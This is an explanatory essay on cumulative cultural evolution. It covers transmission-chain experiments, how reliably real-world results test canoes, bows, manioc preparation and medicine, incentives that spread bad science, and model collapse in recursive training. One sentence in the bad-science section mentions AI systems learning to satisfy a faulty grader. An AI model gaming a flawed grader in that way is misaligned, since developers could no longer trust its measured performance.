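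The chain experiments support much of this. In the 2008 experiment with alien languages, participants could reproduce a language perfectly only after it had drifted into a form that was easy to guess. Claidière, Kirby, Smith and Joël Fagot ran a similar experiment with baboons, which had to reproduce patterns of four squares on a grid. Each baboon's answers became the patterns for the next. Over the generations the patterns became more compact, often resembling Tetris pieces, and the baboons made fewer mistakes.

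Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied in 2002 that selective copying still matters despite attraction. In their models, when a few attractors are strong, learners quickly settle on one or another and the intermediate forms disappear. Which attractor becomes common then depends on whom people choose to copy, even if that choice affects any one learner much less than the attractors do.

Attraction also doesn't easily explain knowledge that no learner would arrive at alone. If the human mind tended towards sealskin boots and kayaks, Franklin's men could have worked out the boots from a few glimpses of the Netsilik, and the Polar Inuit could have rebuilt the kayaks they remembered. People have to copy the details of such things because their own minds would not supply them. Kirby describes a drawing experiment he ran with Monica Tamariz. When people copied an abstract drawing from memory, it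 became simpler as it passed down the chain. When they could look at it while copying, the drawings still changed but stayed as complex as the original.

Defenders of attraction can answer that attractors lie in people's surroundings as well as in their minds. Builders everywhere may arrive at similar hulls because water resists every boat in the same way. That is true of boats, but an attractor that works through results in the world is an environmental test. It affects only people who take their boats out, whereas an attractor in the mind also affects people who merely repeat what they have heard. A practice needs more faithful copying the further it is from what both kinds of attractor would lead people to produce anyway. A kayak frame needs a great deal of faithful copying, while nursery rhymes probably need very little.

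## Experiments in which results are tested

In other experiments, people make something and the experimenters measure how well it works, using a tape measure, a stopwatch or a computer's score. The next person in the chain sees both the product and its result. Products often improve along these chains, which include an environmental test. The students who passed on a rule about bars had no such test, because they never found out whether their answers were right.

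### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, gave people five minutes to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. In a second task, people had five minutes to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Ten chains of ten people took part in each task. A new person joined every two and a half minutes. Each person watched others build for five minutes, then built for five minutes and left. Participants could talk to one another, and the experimenters kept every product on display with its measurement beside it.

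The first planes flew an average of 2.3 metres and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. Towers grew from 34 to 53 cm. The difference between the first and tenth towers was only just statistically significant, but the upward trend over all ten positions was clear.

People who had not taken part rated photographs of the products for similarity. They found planes and towers from the same chain more alike than those from different chains, as expected if participants were copying. Products from different chains also became more alike towards the end. This could reflect shared biases, which also make chains converge when results are not tested. Many of these participants had probably folded paper planes before. But drift towards a familiar shape would not by itself explain why planes flew three times as far.

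The experiment had no comparison group of people who practised alone, so it could not show whether ten people in a chain do better than one person who keeps trying.

Some learners do not improve over generations even when their results can be measured. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, gave a similar tower task to children aged four to six. Twenty-one children built alone, and 80 built in chains of ten, where each child saw earlier towers. The chains did not progress beyond what children could build by themselves.

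### Bigger groups and a harder tool

In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the effect of group size with a computer game. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that 366 male students played it for 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players were first shown how to make two virtual tools. Arrowheads were simple and earned little, while fishing nets earned more but were harder to make and more likely to fail. Between rounds, each player could look at one tool made by another member of the group, with the members ranked by score. The groups of 8 and 16 made the best tools.

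Small groups were also more likely to give up nets and make only arrowheads, which Henrich and colleagues consider a laboratory example of the losses Henrich's model predicts. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. A group of 16 is far more likely than a pair to include someone who still makes nets, even if its members are no more skilled. Andersson and Read argued that, given this advantage, too many of the larger groups had lost the net. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), the team estimated that a person playing alone would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads in the last round. If group members acted independently, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* still made nets would be 0.8 to the power *n*. The table compares this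 with what happened.

| Group size | Number of groups | Groups making only arrowheads at the end | Number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The counts are close to the expected numbers, so they give no sign that people in large groups were worse at making nets. They don't show that these people were better either, because the share of players making nets rose with group size only by an amount that could easily be chance. Large groups kept the net mainly because they had more people who might keep it. This helps a population, since one remaining net-maker can teach others, but it doesn't mean that a large group makes its members more skilled. The dispute did not concern the other finding, that larger groups improved their tools more.

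Other experimenters have found benefits from larger groups. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a benefit when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues reported in 2014 on two experiments, one with image-editing software and one with complicated knots. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that some chains had one person in each generation, who learned from one predecessor, while others had five, who could all learn from the five before them. The chains of five did markedly better.

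Skills can degrade when each learner has only one predecessor to copy. In *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (2025), errors built up as knots passed along chains of learners, and people made more errors on the sheet bend than on the figure-eight knot.

### When four examples were no help

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with 543 students in Western Australia. They returned to paper planes, but had people throw from a chair so that height and running would not affect the distance. Before folding a plane, some participants studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation, depending on the condition. They had a minute and a half for each plane and could see its best distance. Others worked alone, folding eight planes and studying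 their own previous one each time.

| What participants studied | Participants | Chains | Change in average flight, first to eighth plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own previous plane | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | 128 | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | 128 | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | 256 | 8 | −0.23 m |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, even though people with four planes to study had better examples available. In the first generation, before any copying, the best plane in a group of four flew farther on average than the best of two, as expected with more attempts to choose from.

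People who saw only one plane could not choose whom to copy, so their gain cannot have come from finding the best teacher. In Henrich's equation, a chain with one person per generation improves only if the average copy is better than the original. These participants could still judge the plane they saw, and they copied it more closely if it had flown far and presumably changed it more if it had not.

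The single-plane chains improved by about as much as people who practised alone. Fay and colleagues advise caution about this comparison, because someone working alone folded eight planes and a chain member folded only one. But both groups went through eight rounds of folding and testing. Handing the plane to a new person after each round preserved the earlier work but did not improve it beyond what one person could achieve alone.

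### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation for these experiments' different results is how easily participants could ignore bad examples. Derex's players could go straight to a tool made by a high scorer. Fay and colleagues point out that Muthukrishna's participants also knew everyone's score and tended to copy the most successful person. In the knot experiment, most of them chose to look at only one person's work. A larger group gave them a better person to copy, and they did not have to study the others. Fay's participants had to examine every plane, including those that flew badly.

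Fay and colleagues suggest that this overloaded people's memory. A person can hold only about four items in mind at once, and a plane, its distance and the way to fold it already make three. Caldwell and Millen had also found no benefit from seeing more planes in an earlier experiment, published in 2010, but they gave people the same total time however many planes there were, which left less time for each. Fay's team gave every plane its own minute and a half, and extra planes still did not help.

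To test the memory explanation, Fay and colleagues had people rate how similar each new plane was to the ones its maker had seen. Average similarity fell by about a third of a point on a 0-to-9 scale for each additional plane the maker had studied. The researchers interpret this as less faithful copying.

This is weak evidence, because similarity would fall even if everyone had a perfect memory. The raters compared each new plane with every plane its maker had studied. Someone who saw four different designs and copied one exactly might score 9 for that one and 3 for each of the others, an average of 4.5. Someone who saw only one plane and copied it exactly would score 9. People who combined ideas from several planes would also score low without having forgotten anything. Fay and colleagues recognise that combining ideas may have contributed, since planes had more folds when their makers had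 seen more examples.

The number of attempts may matter too. Each of Fay's chain members folded only one plane, so someone who combined two designs could not try again if the combination flew badly. Derex's players had 15 rounds, so they could abandon a poor idea.

Henrich and colleagues attribute the 2010 result to the difficulty of the task. On an easy task, a few people can sustain improvement and more people add little. That could explain why the number of planes made no difference in 2010, but not why Fay's participants improved with one example and failed to improve with four.

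Experiments on communication better fit the explanation based on ease of judgement. Fay and colleagues describe studies in which larger populations developed more effective sets of signs when members met in pairs. Each person had only one partner's sign to compare with their own at a time, and could adopt it if it seemed better. Over many meetings, good signs spread through the whole population. Access to many people may therefore be most useful when learners meet them, or their work, one at a time.

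### A faster wheel, but no better grasp of it

In 2019 Derex and three colleagues tested whether a device could improve while its makers' understanding stayed the same. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements.

Two physical properties determined how quickly the wheel covered the track. The wheel is easier to set spinning when its weights are close to the axle. It also gets a better start with more weight at the top and on the downhill side, because that weight falls as the wheel begins to turn. The best wheel is a compromise, since moving a weight outwards for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

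Seventy students in Lille took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The students then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast.

On the last attempt, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so roughly 70% of the gap had closed after four handovers. Understanding did not improve, as the first students scored 4.6 out of 10 on the predictions and the fifth scored 4.5. Guessing would give about 3.3.

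In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about where to put extra weight for a good start, and only six got both ideas. The other 18 inherited theories with nothing useful in them. Wheels in the 14 chains with theories improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without them.

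Inherited theories changed what students tried. Students who learned only that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the starting push. Students who inherited the other half of the explanation showed the reverse. Their narrower experience probably caused this, because students with no theory who happened to build only one kind of wheel had similarly uneven understanding.

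This narrowing did not slow the wheels down, because students' gains on one principle roughly offset their losses on the other. Derex and colleagues expect it to do more harm in a task with many dimensions. For example, a bow-maker who inherits a correct theory about the wood's thickness might neglect its length, its taper, the string and the arrows.

### How much understanding the wheel needed

Olivier Morin, a theorist of cultural attraction, praised the experiment but questioned what followed from it. He objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding, as Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports. The students largely avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, and their predictions were better than guesses. Derex and colleagues agree that good intuitions probably sped up the improvement. The result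 shows that the wheel could get faster without understanding growing, but not that people could have improved it with no understanding at all.

There was also little reason for understanding to grow in the chains without theories, because the fifth student had the same five attempts as the first, plus two examples, but no explanation. In the chains where students could explain themselves, prediction scores rose faster, by an estimated 0.44 points per generation. The estimate is imprecise (plausible range 0.03 to 0.81), and five generations are too few to show whether such gains would continue, though physicists have built a very accurate theory of wheels by passing on explanations and testing them.

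The experiment shows that performance can improve faster than understanding when each attempt gets a quick and accurate score. The students could keep a fast wheel and discard a slow one even if they had the wrong explanation for the difference, or no explanation.

### Keeping a rare discovery

A student could reproduce a wheel design by copying four numbers, but a method that people must remember is harder to preserve. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2022, Bill Thompson and colleagues had people put items in order and pass on their procedures for doing so, which computer scientists call sorting algorithms. A few participants discovered unusually effective procedures that were difficult to learn. Those procedures persisted when learners could choose successful teachers and tended to disappear otherwise.

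This resembles Henrich's model, in which most copies of a hard skill are worse than the original. If a discovery is rare, a learner who picks a teacher at random will probably never pick the person who made it. If it is also hard to learn, some of those who do pick that person will fail to learn it. When learners choose successful teachers instead, more of them try to learn the discovery, so it is more likely that at least one will master it.

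The plane experiment suggests that *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* goes too far in treating such selective copying as enough for culture to accumulate without accurate understanding. Fay's participants copied a plane more closely the farther it had flown, and this preference was about equally strong in every condition. Yet the planes did not improve when people had two or four to study. A preference for successful examples helps only if people can also reproduce what made them successful and someone occasionally improves on them.

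### The benefit of partial separation

Copying the most successful person can also stop a group from exploring. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students in Montpellier work in groups of six to develop a virtual remedy for a virus. On each of 72 trials, a player mixed three ingredients and received a score. The six starting ingredients could make 56 mixtures, two of which produced a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 and B3 in the same mixture.

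In half of the groups, all six players could see one another's mixtures and scores after every trial. Derex and Boyd divided each of the other groups into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players in these groups saw only their partner's work. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups, out of 12 | Partly connected groups, out of 12 |
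|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the two arrangements had been equally good, all seven would have been in the same arrangement by chance in only about 1 in 220 experiments.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, others usually adopted it within a trial or two, so all six players were soon refining the same line of discoveries. Starting the other line would have meant much lower scores for a while. These groups reached their best mixture after about 35 trials on average and then stopped improving. Separate pairs progressed more slowly, but they often followed different lines and so had new discoveries to share when they met.

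Separation did not always produce this variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had chosen the same line. In two groups, a visit came too early, and pairs that had started on different lines converged because the pair that was behind switched to the more successful line.

The game's design favours separation because progress eventually requires combining two lines, and players can learn an ingredient just by looking up how to make it. Derex and Boyd acknowledge that a real community of two people would lose skills through accident and poor copying. They expect the best arrangement outside the laboratory to be a compromise between keeping knowledge and keeping it varied. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Divide and conquer*, using a mathematical model in which culture accumulated most at intermediate levels of separation.

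Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an experiment in 2012 with the opposite result. Participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better even though the map had many misleading local peaks. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to how players could move. On the map, a player could jump from any point to any other, so one bold guess could lead a group away from a poor spot. In the remedy game, a player could not reach B3 without first finding B1 and B2. Inventions often depend on earlier ones in this way, so the remedy game is the better guide to technology that develops over many stages. Searching the map may be closer to adjusting a finished design.

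Contact has another effect when new tools do not replace old ones. In a simulation in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, a single population of 50 people had about 40,000 tools, compared with about 8,000 when the modellers split it into two halves with no contact. An occasional migrant set off a burst of new combinations, which then faded. With frequent migration, toolkits became larger and nearly identical everywhere. The simulated people never gave up a promising tool for a neighbour's better one, so contact could not narrow their search as it did in Montpellier. The modellers also made every combination of major inventions useful, which exaggerates the gain from contact.

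Separation therefore helps when people would otherwise drop one line of work for another before developing either very far, but only if the groups later meet. Pairs that never exchanged visits could have found A3 or B3, but a pair that had worked on only one line would have had nothing to combine it with.

### Short tasks with clear scores

The tasks in these experiments are simpler than building a kayak. The wheel had a best possible design that people could approach within an hour or two, and a person folding planes alone did as well as a chain. In a related experiment from 2015, Derex and Boyd found that groups made more complex artefacts than individuals who worked for the same amount of time. But a person who cannot make something in a single session may still be able to make it in a month. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether a chain can produce something that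 nobody could invent alone in a lifetime.

The effect of group size has depended heavily on the task, so averaging the existing experiments would give a poor estimate of its effect in a real society. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (2018) also urges caution about drawing conclusions from simplified laboratory cultures. Most participants in the adult experiments were university students who already knew how to read a score, follow instructions and, in many cases, fold a paper plane.

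Participants also had little reason to withhold what they knew. In the wheel experiment, part of each student's pay depended on how well the next student did. The Pacific canoe-builders whom Rivers described had no such reason to share. An experiment that lets people copy freely and rewards them for helping their successors cannot show how often secrecy or rivalry would stop knowledge from being passed on.

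Above all, the experimenters decided what counted as success, measured it within minutes and displayed the score beside the product. The scores were also reliable. In Fay's experiment, a plane's longest flight correlated at 0.89 with the average of its other two, so participants could be fairly sure that a high-scoring plane was a good one. A hunter's catch on a single day is much less reliable evidence of the bow's quality.

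## Practices that the world tests well and practices it tests badly

Outside the laboratory, people get no score for a practice and have to judge it by what happens when they use it, which is much easier for some practices than for others. A badly built canoe may sink on its first voyage, but people may eat a badly prepared root for years before they see any harm.

### Canoes at sea

In 1908 the French philosopher Alain (Émile-Auguste Chartier) applied Darwin's reasoning to boats. He argued that a very bad boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. A century later, Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, looked for signs of this process in Polynesian canoes.

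Polynesians descend from a single cultural group that began spreading across the region 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, so canoes on different islands probably started out alike and then diverged. Rogers and Ehrlich used a survey published in the 1930s to record 134 canoe features in Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. They classed 96 as functional, such as the way builders lashed on an outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads.

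For each pair of island groups, Rogers and Ehrlich calculated what share of the features found in either group occurred in only one. If two groups have 20 features each and share 10, they differ in 20 out of 30, or 67%. Symbolic features differed more than functional ones, which implies that they changed faster after the groups separated. When Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" at random 10,000 times, they got a gap at least as large only 56 times.

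They concluded that selection had removed most changes to the functional parts. Simulations suggest that up to half of the people on long voyages may have died, so a bad change could be fatal.

The gap is better established than this explanation for it. Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, cite John Skoyles's objection that many other processes could have produced the same pattern. Rogers and Ehrlich would also have treated a gap in the opposite direction as a sign of selection, since selection can speed up change by favouring new designs. They think islanders may have changed their carvings to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If so, hulls would seem to change slowly by comparison even if the sea had no effect on their design.

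The result may also depend on which features the survey recorded. Beheim and Bell merged or dropped many of them, leaving 65. Hawaii had 24 of these and New Zealand 23, the lowest counts, although neither place lacked canoe designs. New Zealand's trees were so large that builders no longer needed outriggers or double hulls. Beheim and Bell suspect that the data underrepresent designs unique to these islands.

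Shennan, in *Canoes and cultural evolution*, accepts that selection acted on the functional features but points out that it could have worked in two ways. People with bad canoes may have drowned, or people may have watched how different canoes performed and copied the better ones. Copying would have been much faster. It would also have taught people more, because a crew that returns in a damaged canoe can report which lashing broke. When a crew disappears, people on shore can't tell whether the hull, the lashings or the weather was to blame, and any good ideas in the canoe's design may be lost with the bad ones.

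Even if Rogers and Ehrlich are right, slow change shows only that people kept designs that worked, not that canoes improved. It also suggests that a severe test can protect a tradition. Rogers and Ehrlich note that canoe-building knowledge in Oceania is now eroding rapidly because people no longer need it to survive.

### Bows that work better than their makers can explain

A hunter sees how his bow performs every time he shoots, and a poor shot rarely kills him. Among the Hadza, foragers in north-central Tanzania, more than 95% of men own a bow, and bows provide most of the meat. Boys start making their own as young as three.

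Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied how well Hadza bow-makers understand the bows they make, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). They asked 64 skilled makers, aged 15 to 77, how small changes to a bow would affect its noise or the speed of the arrow, such as whether the arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow. The researchers then compared the answers with experimental and engineering research.

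The makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did not appear to understand more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance.

If decades of daily shooting don't improve a man's understanding of bows, hunting probably tests the bow as a whole and reveals little about its parts. An arrow can miss because of the bow, the wind, the hunter's aim or the animal's movement. Over a season, a hunter may notice that one bow works better than another and copy it, much as students improved a wheel without understanding it better. Features that make little difference to the catch probably follow custom, because hunting gives people no reason to change them.

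The interviews may underestimate what the makers know, because a man might feel with his hands that a bow is too stiff and still be unable to answer a question about it. Harris also stresses that the makers did understand some key aspects of their bows, so the study shows only that people can make a good bow without understanding it completely.

### Manioc and slow poison

Bitter manioc, also called cassava, contains compounds that release cyanide. A large dose causes vomiting and diarrhoea within hours, while smaller doses over many years can cause goitre and nerve damage. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day making the roots safe. They scrape, grate and wash them, boil the liquid, and let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them.

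Henrich uses manioc to argue that people are sometimes better off trusting tradition than their own judgement. In a passage in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he imagines a Tukanoan mother who drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate illness, so a shorter method would save her hours of work and seem safe. Her family would fall ill years later, and she would have little reason to suspect the manioc. Children learning the full method would rarely have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the method works.

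Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, question whether the Tukanoans need so much trust. Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich had used, told them that the final wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer. The wait also takes very little work, while the laborious steps have obvious benefits. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may like this bread only because they grew up with it. But even an acquired taste gives a cook an immediate reason to keep the step, and the taste protects her family as long as bread that tastes right is also safe.

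In Bandundu, a region of what was then Zaire, people shortened a safe method of preparing manioc after a new highway brought traders from the capital, Kinshasa, in 1975. Banea, Poulter and Rosling report in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire* that women there used to soak the roots for four or five nights. The traders wanted them soaked for only two or three, because softer roots broke up on the lorries. The women often cut the soaking to one or two nights, mainly so that they could sell more. Researchers linked these shortcuts to konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses the legs.

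The women knew that eating such roots could cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, but they were very poor and needed the money. Buyers in the city apparently did not fall ill, perhaps because the poison kept breaking down during storage and transport. Traders therefore paid for roots that survived the journey, while the families who grew them were harmed.

The neighbouring region of Bas-Zaire had supplied Kinshasa for decades, but women there always soaked manioc for at least four nights, and nobody reported konzo. Their staple was a steamed manioc loaf that cooks could make only from well-softened roots. Bandundu's staple, a flour porridge, did not require such soft roots. As with the Tukanoans' bread, a requirement that cooks could check by touch helped protect people from a danger they could not see. But people in Bas-Zaire were also less poor, so the comparison can't show how much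 the soaking rule mattered by itself.

Banea and colleagues also asked two women in Bandundu to prepare roots using three of the shortcuts, and measured the cyanide-releasing compounds left in the flour. The level considered safe is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

| Preparation | Soaking | Cyanide-releasing compounds (mg per kg of flour) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole roots, dried for four days | 1 night | 115 |
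| Small pieces, dried for part of a day | 1 night | 26 |
| Small pieces, dried for one day | 2 nights | 185 |

A cook who soaked the small pieces for an extra night as a precaution would have made the flour seven times as poisonous. The softer pieces dried so quickly that the poison stopped breaking down too early. The women carried out each method only once, so the exact figures may not be typical. Nobody could have guessed this result from looking at the roots. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works to adapt it to new conditions. In this case, the general idea that soaking removes poison would have misled the cook.

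Konzo is also an unreliable sign of bad preparation, because the body needs certain amino acids to neutralise cyanide and malnourished people may not have enough of them. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* (2021) finds a prominent role for nutrition. The same porridge might therefore paralyse one child but not another. Other damage is even harder for parents to notice. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024) describes evidence of impaired thinking in children who live in konzo regions but don't have the disease.

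People seem to take precautions more readily when they can see the harm. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* compares how many households adopted a method of wetting flour to reduce its cyanide. In two Mozambican villages with few or no new cases of konzo, 30–40% of households adopted it, and in a third village even fewer did. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where konzo was occurring every year, 68–94% did.

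### Why useless cures spread

Bloodletting was one of the main medical treatments in Europe for centuries. In 2015, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier considered three explanations for its popularity: it worked, prestigious physicians recommended it, or people found the idea intuitively appealing. They searched anthropological records and found that many unrelated peoples practised bloodletting, for different illnesses and in different ways. This makes it unlikely that either its effectiveness or the prestige of Western physicians explains its popularity.

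They then ran transmission chains in the United States, where bloodletting is not a customary treatment. Stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common treatments. In one experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting. These chains show that the idea of bloodletting is easy to remember and pass on, as an attractor should be. They do not show that people would keep using bloodletting on the sick after seeing the results.

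A treatment can seem to work even when it does harm. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people with a fever would recover without treatment, and that bloodletting reduces this to 70. A physician who bleeds every patient sees most of them recover and never finds out about the ten who would otherwise have lived. Vaccination, by contrast, works but often meets hostility, which *Talk by Helena Miton* also explains by the way people think. When a vaccine prevents a disease, parents see only a healthy child, who might have stayed healthy anyway.

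A treatment can even spread because it fails. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled treatments that people adopt after seeing others use them. If a treatment doesn't work, patients stay ill and keep using it, so more people see them using it. Some patients give up on it, but it can gain more users than it loses.

In a simplified model, each day that a patient uses a treatment, there is a 20% chance that someone else adopts it. The treatment spreads if each user passes it on to an average of more than one other person, and otherwise it dies out.

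| Treatment | Length of illness | Chance of giving up each day | Average days of use | Converts per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 days | 0% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Useless | 20 days | 10% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmful | 40 days | 10% | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Useless, with less patient users | 20 days | 30% | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The effective treatment dies out because it cures people before they have shown it to enough others. The useless one spreads, and one that prolongs the illness spreads slightly faster. But if patients give up on treatments more readily, the useless one also dies out.

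The advantage of the useless treatment depends on people noticing who uses a treatment but not how quickly they recover. It can also disappear if patients remember what helped. If everyone falls ill three times and returns to a treatment unless they gave up on it before, each user of the effective treatment converts 2.4 people in total, compared with about 2.0 for the useless one. Tanaka and colleagues also find that useless remedies spread better only under certain circumstances. The model is most plausible for long or rare illnesses, where people have few chances to compare treatments.

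### When people reward the wrong result

Traders in Bandundu could judge manioc quickly and fairly reliably, but they tested whether the roots survived a lorry journey, not whether they were safe to eat. *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, describes a similar problem in research. In their model, laboratories test hypotheses and publish mostly positive results. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to produce new laboratories, which inherit their methods with small changes. Careful work produces fewer false positives but takes longer.

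Carelessness can help a laboratory get more positive results. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true and that every laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. A careful laboratory tests 60 hypotheses a year and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. It gets about 7.5 positive results, of which 2.7 are false. A careless laboratory tests 100 hypotheses a year and wrongly confirms 30% of the false ones. It gets 35 positive results, of which 27 are false. If universities hire researchers based on how many papers they publish, the careless laboratory will train more of the next generation.

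In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, laboratories put less and less effort into their methods, and false findings became more common. This could happen without anyone cheating. Young researchers could sincerely copy the methods of successful laboratories, and copying them faithfully would only preserve the problem, because they would be choosing whom to copy by a misleading sign of success. Developers face a related problem when AI systems learn to satisfy a faulty grader.

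Smaldino and McElreath also examined reviews of behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a real but small effect, and this did not improve over that period despite repeated warnings. The finding is consistent with their model but does not confirm it, because the model predicts that methods get worse, while the reviews show that they stayed poor. Researchers could also have kept running small studies because large ones are expensive.

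### What trials and replication add

A controlled trial shows how similar patients fare without the treatment, which a physician cannot learn from treated patients alone. In the fever example, 70% of patients recover with bloodletting and 80% recover without it. In a trial with only ten patients in each group, the group that received bloodletting would still do at least as well as the other about 40% of the time, by chance. With 100 patients in each group, this would happen about 6% of the time, and with 1,000, almost never. A physician might need years to see that many similar cases, and would probably not remember them accurately.

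How patients are assigned to groups matters as much as how many there are. In 1835, the French physician Pierre Louis published a comparison of 77 patients with pneumonia. Of those who received bloodletting in the first four days, 44% died, compared with 25% of those who received it later. The figures cast doubt on a standard treatment, but Louis had no comparison group without bloodletting, and the second group included only people who had already survived the first few days. Assigning patients at random prevents this kind of selection bias, because sicker patients are equally likely to end up in either group. If the people who judge recovery don't know who received the treatment, their hopes for it can't affect the result.

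Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result holds. If the careful laboratory in the earlier example repeated the studies behind all 35 of the careless laboratory's positive findings, it would confirm about 6.4 of the 8 true ones and only about 1.4 of the 27 false ones. About 83% of the confirmed findings would be true, compared with 23% of the original 35. One careful repetition removes most of the errors but also loses a few real discoveries.

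But replication has to affect careers as well as the scientific record. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in methods but did not stop it. A careless laboratory can still do well if nobody checks its false findings, or if it publishes enough new ones to make up for those that fail to replicate.

Trials do not make slow harm appear any sooner. A trial of manioc preparation that waited for people to develop goitre or paralysis could take years, and it would be unethical. Measuring cyanide in the flour is much faster, but it is useful only because researchers already know that cyanide does the damage. Measuring bitterness instead would repeat the mistake of Henrich's imagined mother.

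### Features of a good test

The world tests a practice well when results come quickly and with little noise. A quick result arrives while people can still remember what they did and change it, as when a hunter sees an arrow fall short. When there is little noise, a better practice usually produces a better result. People can make up for noise with more observations, which is why a large trial can detect a difference that a village healer would miss.

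The test should also make clear what caused the result. When a canoe sinks, its builders learn that something was wrong but not which part to change. People can still preserve a whole design under such a test, but they will find it harder to improve one part at a time.

Failure needs to harm the people who choose the practice, or they have little reason to change it. The traders in Bandundu could keep asking for short-soaked roots because other people's children ate them. But the harm shouldn't be so severe that it destroys the knowledge, as it would if an island's only canoe-builders drowned in a bad canoe.

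Finally, the result should not depend on what anyone with a stake in the practice believes about it. A physician's confidence in bloodletting does nothing to keep a patient alive, but it can affect whether the physician records that patient as improved. Reviewers can accept a scientific paper because they find it convincing, even if its main finding is false. Repeating the experiment is a more independent test, as long as the people repeating it are as willing to report a failure as a success.

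## Models trained on earlier models' output without a check

If a developer trains each new model on all of the previous model's output, good or bad, the models form a transmission chain with no environmental test. The simplest chain of this kind uses only a bell curve and some random numbers, and its rate of decline is easy to calculate.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 adults and fits a bell curve to them. The mean and the variance (how spread out the heights are) define the curve. The researcher uses the curve to generate 100 new heights, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the generated heights, and repeats the process.

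The usual estimate of variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It tends to be slightly too low, because the samples cluster more tightly around their own mean than around the true mean. With *n* samples, the estimate averages (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance is left, compared with about 99% if each generation had 10,000 samples.

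Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias, so the expected variance stays the same in every generation. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in any one chain still shrinks to zero. This happens because the changes multiply. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the starting variance, although the two changes average zero. The average across chains stays up because a few chains have unusually large variances. In the example with 100 heights, the median chain would have about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with *n* − 1, and about 13% with *n*.

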